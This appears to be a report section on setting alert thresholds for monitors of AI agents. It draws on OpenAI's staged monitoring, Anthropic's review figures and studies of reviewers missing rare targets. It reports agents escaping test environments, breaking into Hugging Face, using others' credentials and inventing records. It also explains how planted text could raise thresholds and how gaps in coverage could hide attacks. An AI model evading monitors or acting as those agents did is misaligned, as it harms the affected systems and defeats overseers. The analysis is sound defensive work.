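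Even when reviewers read carefully, an outsider can tamper with the harmless data by planting text that makes agents' sessions look suspicious without causing harm. A thousand such sessions in a million would double the number of false alarms at C, and reviewers would correctly label all of them harmless. The next recalibration would then raise the threshold, and the real attack could follow. The operator can limit this by calibrating partly on work that never uses outside content. But that work probably scores lower than the rest, so a threshold based on it alone would cause too many false alarms on sessions that use the web.

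## What developers report about deployed monitors

In the monitoring system that OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026, an agent's activity passes through several automated stages, each with its own threshold, before anyone at the company sees it. Describing such a system as having a single threshold between the monitor and its reviewers is therefore a simplification. Developers have published a fair amount about how often such systems raise alerts but very little about how many attacks they miss.

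### OpenAI's four stages

The first stage takes the least compute. It uses activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activations for patterns associated with misbehaviour. OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms, according to a detailed account in Spanish, Diario TI's *OpenAI*. A language model then reviews whatever the probes flag, including the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If this model also flags the activity, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a last stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

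OpenAI is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity the probes didn't flag.

NDTV Profit reports that two workloads skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. They are reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's most capable models and OpenAI employees' use of Codex, a coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means that they would flag too much of this activity to save the reviewing model any work.

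Even after four stages, false alarms limit what OpenAI can do with the alerts. High-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, but according to Diario TI only those from frontier training can page someone at any hour. OpenAI pages staff about other traffic only during working hours, and it has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic, even though that traffic gets one of the more thorough automated reviews. An attack that the monitor flags on Friday night may have done most of its damage by Monday, which lowers c_miss and weakens the case for a sensitive threshold.

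### How stages change the choice of threshold

The first threshold can be so low because a false alarm at that stage uses only the computing time for a second look. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that an August version of OpenAI's system added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

Suppose the operator in the running example adds a second stage that costs 0.01 units per session it reads. It catches 90% of the attacks it receives and flags 1% of the harmless sessions, and people read only what it flags. With ten attacks in a million sessions, the monthly averages are:

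| First threshold | Sessions sent to the second stage | Attacks caught | False alerts people read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | about 1,000 | 5.4 | 10 | 46,000 |
| B | about 10,000 | 7.2 | 100 | 28,200 |
| A | about 50,000 | 8.6 | 500 | 15,500 |
| None (send everything) | 1,000,000 | 9.0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Adding a second stage changes the best threshold from B to A and cuts the monthly cost of 30,000 units by about half. If attacks were ten times as common or ten times as damaging, sending everything to the second stage would cost least, at 120,000 units compared with 146,000 for A. An operator could therefore have good reason to skip the first stage for its most dangerous workloads, even if that stage worked well on them.

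The example depends on the second stage's error rates on sessions that the first stage has already flagged as suspicious. Suppose testers ran the second stage alone on a million ordinary harmless sessions and it flagged 1% of them, or 10,000. If its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, the first stage also flags 500 of those sessions, and people get 500 false alerts. If the same sessions mislead both stages, people get all 10,000. The possible range for detection is much narrower, between 85% and 90%. An operator therefore has to measure the second stage's false alarm rate on sessions that the first stage flagged.

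A random sample like OpenAI's 5% would add about 47,500 sessions to the 50,000 that reach A, nearly doubling the second stage's work. On average, it would include an attack that A missed once every 40 months. The sample is much better for finding common failures. If a new kind of misbehaviour occurred in 1,000 sessions and the probes missed it every time, about 50 of those sessions would reach the reviewing model. But sampling doesn't help if the reviewing model also fails to recognise the misbehaviour.

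### How little reaches people

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about human review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filters and AI-written summaries then reduce these to about 50 that people read. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review.

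Anthropic's flag rate is close to that of threshold C in the running example, where one alert in 170 was real. If that precision applied here, the 100,000 flags would include nearly 600 attacks, but a random 50 would include at least one in only about one week in four. Whether reviewers see an attack therefore depends almost entirely on how well the filters pick the worst 50, and the last filter sets the effective threshold, not the monitor. At twelve an hour, the pace assumed earlier for security analysts, one person could read 50 transcripts in about four hours, although a long agent transcript can take much longer than five minutes. By the logic of alert budgets, stopping at 50 means Anthropic is acting as if the next transcript were hardly worth reading.

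Escalation rates this low do mean that false alarms are rare. If 0.01% of sessions reach people, the false alarm rate for the whole system can't be much above 0.01%, a tenth of threshold C's. Over OpenAI's range, a million sessions would produce between 10 and 100 alerts. If ten of the million sessions were attacks and the system still caught half of them, between one alert in 20 and one in two would be real. That would be far better than any of the three thresholds achieves alone, but a system that catches no attacks could have the same escalation rate.

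Some activity never reaches a monitor. The AI safety research group METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood until 21 July and estimated that it was set up to cover only 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. At 75% coverage, threshold B's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the same as C's with full coverage. This assumes that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, which may be optimistic if an agent knows where the monitoring stops. OpenAI has since extended its coverage, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

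OpenAI also monitors some outside customers' agents, but its staff don't routinely review those cases. The system can stop a conversation automatically, and the customer has to work out whether the alert was right. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that customers have no general way to resume a conversation it has stopped. A false alarm may therefore leave a customer with a half-finished task, rather than just take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, which is a reason to set a higher threshold than OpenAI would use internally. OpenAI learns less from these alerts, because it doesn't find out which ones were false unless customers report back.

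### What the published tests leave out

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about monitors that review agents' work after the fact. GovAI knew of no other company that had published on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on transcripts of synthetic attacks. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published results how well either company's monitoring works as a whole.

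Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a person. This is a large omission, since there are 100,000 flags a week and only 50 human reviews. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. This would be good evidence of a high detection rate if employees noticed misbehaviour at random, but GovAI objects that they may notice only the obvious cases. If 20 of 100 attacks are obvious and 80 are subtle, a monitor that catches all the obvious ones and a quarter of the subtle ones has a detection rate of 40%. It will still have flagged every attack that employees report if they report only obvious ones.

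GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the whole system sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand in for.

The share of attacks a company responds to is the product of the rates at each stage. If a company monitors 94% of its agents' activity, its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, its filters keep 70% of those and its reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive, it would respond to only about 47% of attacks. It could truthfully publish the 90% figure alone. If the synthetic attacks are unrealistic, the rates measured on them are weak evidence of how the company would handle real ones.

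OpenAI's October announcement partly meets the first and fourth recommendations by describing which workloads the system covers and how fast alerts arrive, but it does not give detection rates. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those running on two related models. Part of that advantage came from OpenAI optimising the monitoring prompt for Sol.

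OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying a real incident from July 2026, in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitors because of this incident, so the replay is a little like testing a detector on its own training data. A later case is better evidence. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But one detection in one known case is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%, and a similar breach that nobody detected wouldn't be counted.

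*How we measure alignment* compares how OpenAI's models behave in artificial tests and in similar situations in production. Contrary to what one might expect, models that often engaged in "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone was testing or grading them) respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests gave roughly the right ranking but the wrong rates. If monitors are similar, an operator can put more trust in a finding that one monitor beats another on synthetic attacks than in the detection rate of either. This is only an analogy, because the study measured how models behave, not how well monitors detect that behaviour.

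Synthetic attacks may also differ in kind from real misbehaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it misunderstood a user's instruction about messages. Transcripts written to imitate a scheming model would probably contain more signs of bad intent than a case like this.

An operator can't tell which way to move the threshold just from knowing that synthetic attacks are too easy. Suppose that real attacks are half as likely as synthetic ones to reach each of the running example's thresholds, so that A catches 47.5%, B 40% and C 30%. B is still the best choice at p = 10⁻⁵, but only just, and with slightly harder attacks C would be best. Now suppose instead that real attacks score a bit lower than synthetic ones, so that B still catches 40%, but A catches 90% and C 20%. Then A is best, because half of all attacks score between A and B.

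Outside assessors could check the whole system instead of relying on the companies' figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they examine which flags reach reviewers, how quickly, and what happened to earlier flags. The findings would soon be out of date because developers keep changing their monitoring, and the work can be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, studied the Hugging Face incident, their planned two-day visit took six days, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

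### Classifiers for misuse

Developers have published more precise figures for misuse classifiers, which stop people from obtaining dangerous information from a chatbot. Anthropic's are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which checks users' prompts and the model's answers separately. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples based on a set of rules about what is harmful, and used large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computing. Anthropic's researchers later said that the refusals and extra computing had limited its use.

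In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement, a two-stage system that judges each answer together with the prompt. In one version, they set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that the second stage, used alone, would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, the collection from a free chatbot service. They therefore chose the first threshold to meet a detection target and the second to meet a false-alarm target, much as in the two-stage example above. Because they set the first threshold using only known attacks, a new kind of attack could still score below it.

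The final version uses activation probes as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. This is effectively an upper limit on its false alarm rate, however many real attacks there were. Its precision is unknown because the flag rate includes both correct and false flags. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

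The miss rate on real attempts is also unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues instead count successful attacks by paid testers. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against a new classifier that judges prompt and answer together, less than half the rate. But if the two designs were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least that favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The results also depend on who is attacking. No paid tester found a single method that made the first two-stage version answer all the test questions in full detail, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding such a method.

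Google DeepMind described similar probes for its Gemini models in January 2026, aimed at requests for help with cyberattacks. A change in prompt length can greatly affect how many attacks a probe misses. A standard probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, while the best new design missed 3% without any training on long prompts. When a probe screened cases first and a full language model checked only the roughly 8% that needed a closer look, there were fewer errors than when the language model checked everything. The miss rates come from test attacks, so they have the same weakness as Anthropic's.

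An operator should not expect a false alarm rate as low as 0.05% from a monitor for agents. Anthropic's classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which very few ordinary conversations resemble. By contrast, an agent that deletes files or changes permissions may be attacking its operator or doing its job. Agent sessions can also be far longer than chats, which raises the false alarm rate per session.

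### What reported incidents say about the base rate

By late 2026, several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These are confirmed attacks by AI agents, so it is tempting to use them as evidence about p.

The most detailed count is the seven test runs in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would be about 2.8 to 14.4, a factor of five. But the runs come from only four incidents, and runs within an incident shared the same faulty test setup. Counting incidents instead widens the interval to a factor of about nine. The estimated rate depends much more on whether one divides by all the transcripts that Anthropic searched or only by its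 cybersecurity test runs.

Neither denominator counts comparable sessions. The tests asked the models to break into computer systems and told them the systems were simulated, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. The relevant number is how many runs had the same kind of task, the same error and a real target within reach. If there were only 70 such runs, the rate would be 10%. An agent that handles invoices would almost never be in that situation, so a rate of 10% would be little help in estimating how often it would attack. Nor is the rate for hacking tests an upper limit on p for office work, where agents have access to customer records and payment systems that the test agents never had.

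Where developers found these incidents also depends on where they looked. OpenAI's July incident began in internal cybersecurity tests, where the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so the incident did not add to its count of attacks in monitored sessions. As developers extend their monitoring and search more old transcripts, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if agents behave no worse.

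Safeguards can also hide attacks. OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done without it. OpenAI also expects some serious failures to be too rare to show up in routine traffic, so it has AI auditors change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An operator can use such findings to make synthetic attacks more realistic, but not to estimate p, because the auditors adjust each situation to provoke a failure, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary work.

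## Experiments on people who review rare alerts

An alert prevents harm only if the person who reads it recognises the attack. The share of attacks that the monitor and the reviewer catch between them is

combined detection rate = TPR × h

where h is the reviewer's hit rate, the share of flagged attacks that the reviewer recognises. The running example has so far assumed that h is 1. Even if h is lower but the same at every threshold, it affects the choice, because each extra flagged attack is worth less. At p = 10⁻⁵, B is better than C only if reviewers recognise more than 45% of the attacks they see. But experiments on people looking for rare targets suggest that h falls when few alerts are real, so it probably depends on the threshold as well.

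Suppose that reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks at threshold C, where one alert in 170 is real, and 60% at B, where one in 1,250 is. These hit rates are assumptions. With ten attacks a month, the averages are:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Assumed hit rate | Attacks caught | False alerts | Cost | Cost with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | about 10,000 | 62,000 | 30,000 |
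| C | 6 | 80% | 4.8 | about 1,000 | 53,000 | 41,000 |

Thresholds B and C now catch the same number of attacks, but C needs a tenth as much reviewing. With C's hit rate at 80%, B is cheaper only if its own hit rate is above about 71%.

The hit rate could be lower at B even if rarity had no effect on people. The extra attacks flagged at B scored too low to reach C, so they may also be harder for people to recognise. If reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks above C but only 40% of those between B and C, moving from C to B catches 0.8 more attacks a month, worth 8,000 units, and adds 9,000 false alerts.

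### Rare targets in pictures and X-rays

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked twelve people to look for a tool among 3 to 18 overlapping pictures of objects. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the displays. People missed 7% of the tools at the 50% rate and 30% at the 1% rate. In another experiment, the researchers mixed common and rare kinds of target, and people missed 11% of the most common kind and 52% of the rarest. This second experiment is closer to a review queue in which minor rule-breaking is common and serious attacks are rare.

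Professionals show this low-prevalence effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in 125 new screeners. The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read just these 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, although one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic,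 where the patients seemed real.

At thresholds B and C, real alerts are rarer than the cancers in that study, and few laboratory experiments test rates below 1%. Some data at such low rates come from a phone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the study behind these figures, describes the relationship between frequency and hit rate as logarithmic. If that held for alerts, the hit rate would drop noticeably between C and B, since real alerts are about seven times rarer at B. But the game's frequencies are for individual kinds of item, not all threats together, and playing a phone game is very different from reviewing alerts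 on a security team.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none in a search for lesions, even among novices.

### Hasty key presses

Some of the misses in these experiments may be slips of the finger. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among objects that did not overlap. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The miss rates were:

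| Displays with a tool | No correction possible | Correction possible, first answer | Correction possible, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Even people without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but answered too quickly. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect of that size.

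They doubted that rarity caused many misses in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of less than three. They cited a 2003 study that found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But that study measured the area under the ROC curve, which, as Evans and colleagues point out, can stay the same when people move their threshold and change which errors they make. The later clinical result also makes it hard to blame the whole effect on hasty key presses. Letting reviewers reopen an alert they have just dismissed is still a simple precaution.

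### A higher bar or a shorter search

Two other explanations are that people demand more evidence before calling something a target, and that they give up searching sooner. If they demand more evidence, they should miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms, and they will have looked at some of the missed targets and dismissed them. If they give up sooner, they should answer "nothing there" faster and miss many targets without ever looking at them.

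*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and become less willing to say that a target is present. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a study by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms but didn't answer "present" any faster, so a habit of rushing the common answer can't fully explain why people miss rare targets.

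In effect, the reviewer is a second detector with an ROC curve and a threshold. Psychologists measure how well a person can tell targets from other things by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06% as tools became rarer. Combined with the miss rates, these averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies. People seem to have been just as able to recognise a tool but less ready to report one. A habit of pressing the "absent" key could produce the same numbers, so d′ can't settle the dispute about hasty answers.

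Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, when targets were rare, people's threshold for calling something a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations, with no clear effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Alert reviewers seldom get such feedback on the alerts they dismiss, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead lower their threshold and count more borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who did that would escalate more harmless sessions.

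Under the expected-cost rule, the threshold should be higher when targets are rare, if the costs stay the same. Evans and colleagues likewise call this shift adaptive in most natural circumstances. But reviewers apply their own sense of the costs. A reviewer who dreads waking a manager over nothing won't act as if a missed attack were 10,000 times worse than a false alarm.

A newer explanation is that most misses of rare targets come from lapses of attention, as *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a study with 60 participants. If this is right, shorter shifts might help more than new instructions.

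### Bursts of frequent targets

The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tested in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also increased false alarms. The newly trained airport screeners also detected more threats after such a burst.

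Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection of the other Ts, whether the extra displays were grouped together or scattered through the task. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. Later experiments showed that feedback was not essential and that the benefit came from making targets seem more common.

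The benefit was also narrow. When people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained that letter. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes were drawn to shapes resembling the frequent extra targets, but people didn't inspect more items. Planting many examples of data theft may therefore help reviewers spot data theft but do little to help them spot sabotage.

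Another approach is to ask people which item most resembles a target instead of whether there is one. Becker and colleagues report that this eliminated the effect in one study, but the effect returned in another when people then had to decide whether the chosen item was a target. Alert reviewers would face the same problem, because after a batch of alerts is ranked by suspicion, someone still has to decide whether to act on the top one.

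### Planted threats as a test of reviewers

Airports in many countries already plant targets routinely. Threat Image Projection software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who reports it learns at once that it was fictitious. Airports use the software mainly to train screeners and check each one's performance. It is less certain whether it also helps them find real threats. *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, CREST's guide for practitioners, warns that the images may not look real enough to make threats seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

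An operator can do something similar by placing synthetic attacks among the alerts. Because the operator knows which alerts it planted, it can measure h directly, but this measures only the reviewer. To measure the combined detection rate, the operator has to put the synthetic attacks through the monitor first and count those the monitor misses.

Planting attacks makes them seem more common than they are, which can raise reviewers' hit rate above its level in an ordinary month. At threshold C, reviewers see about six real attacks and 1,000 false alerts a month. If the operator plants 50 more attacks in one month, the share of alerts that show an attack rises from 0.6% to 5.3%. To keep the share below about 1%, as in the breast screening study, the operator could plant only four a month and would need about a year to reach 50. Even then, if reviewers missed 15 of the 50, the 95% confidence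 interval for the miss rate would run from about 18% to 45%.

The distortion matters less if the operator plants attacks permanently, because the rate is then measured under reviewers' normal working conditions. Bringing the share to 10% would take about 105 planted attacks a month at C and about 1,100 at B. If that raised the hit rate at C from 80% to 90%, it would save 6,000 units a month for about 105 units of extra reviewing, plus the work of writing the attacks. This assumes that reviewers can't tell planted attacks from real ones, and that the two are equally hard to recognise. The operator also needs to tell reviewers that an attack was planted as soon as they escalate it, before anyone shuts down an agent because of it.

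### People reviewing AI agents

Recent experiments suggest that people miss problems in agents' work even when those problems aren't rare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. An operator therefore can't estimate h by asking reviewers how sure they are.

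*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking records of agents' work. When shown a detailed display of every step, participants missed small errors with large consequences. Other displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to trust the agent too much.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines the number of alerts rather than their rarity. In a simulation with 125 agent actions, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 and then got steadily worse. Sending 64% of the actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline, and knows of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions. About two thirds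 of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about rare attacks. But B produces ten times as many alerts as C, and if the same few people had to read them all, fatigue would be another reason to expect a lower hit rate at B.

No experiment seems to have varied how rare real alerts are and measured how many attacks reviewers of AI agents miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on human oversight of AI is largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The closest parallel may be airport screeners who examine bags after an automatic explosives detector has raised an alarm. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on aviation security research, reports that whether screeners go along with the alarm depends on how likely alarms are to be real. It recommends giving screeners clear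 instructions if fewer than half of the bags that trigger an alarm contain explosives, and at B and C far fewer than half of the alerts are real.

The higher bar for evidence seems the most likely part of the low-prevalence effect to carry over to transcripts, because it also appears when there is little to search. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) had 803 people classify single images of skin as cancer or harmless moles. When they got feedback, they missed more cancers if 20% of the images showed cancer than if 50% did. Stopping early could be a bigger problem with transcripts than with pictures, since a reader can skim hundreds of steps and miss the one that matters. Hasty key presses should matter less when each case takes minutes. Transcripts also differ from pictures because anyone who looks at a tool in a picture can recognize it, whereas a harmful step in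 a transcript may look ordinary until the reviewer checks what the user asked for.

A direct test would put the same 50 synthetic attacks in two queues, one matching C's share of real attacks and the other matching B's, and give each queue to different reviewers. At twelve alerts an hour, reviewing all of C's queue once would take about 700 hours, and B's would take about 5,200.
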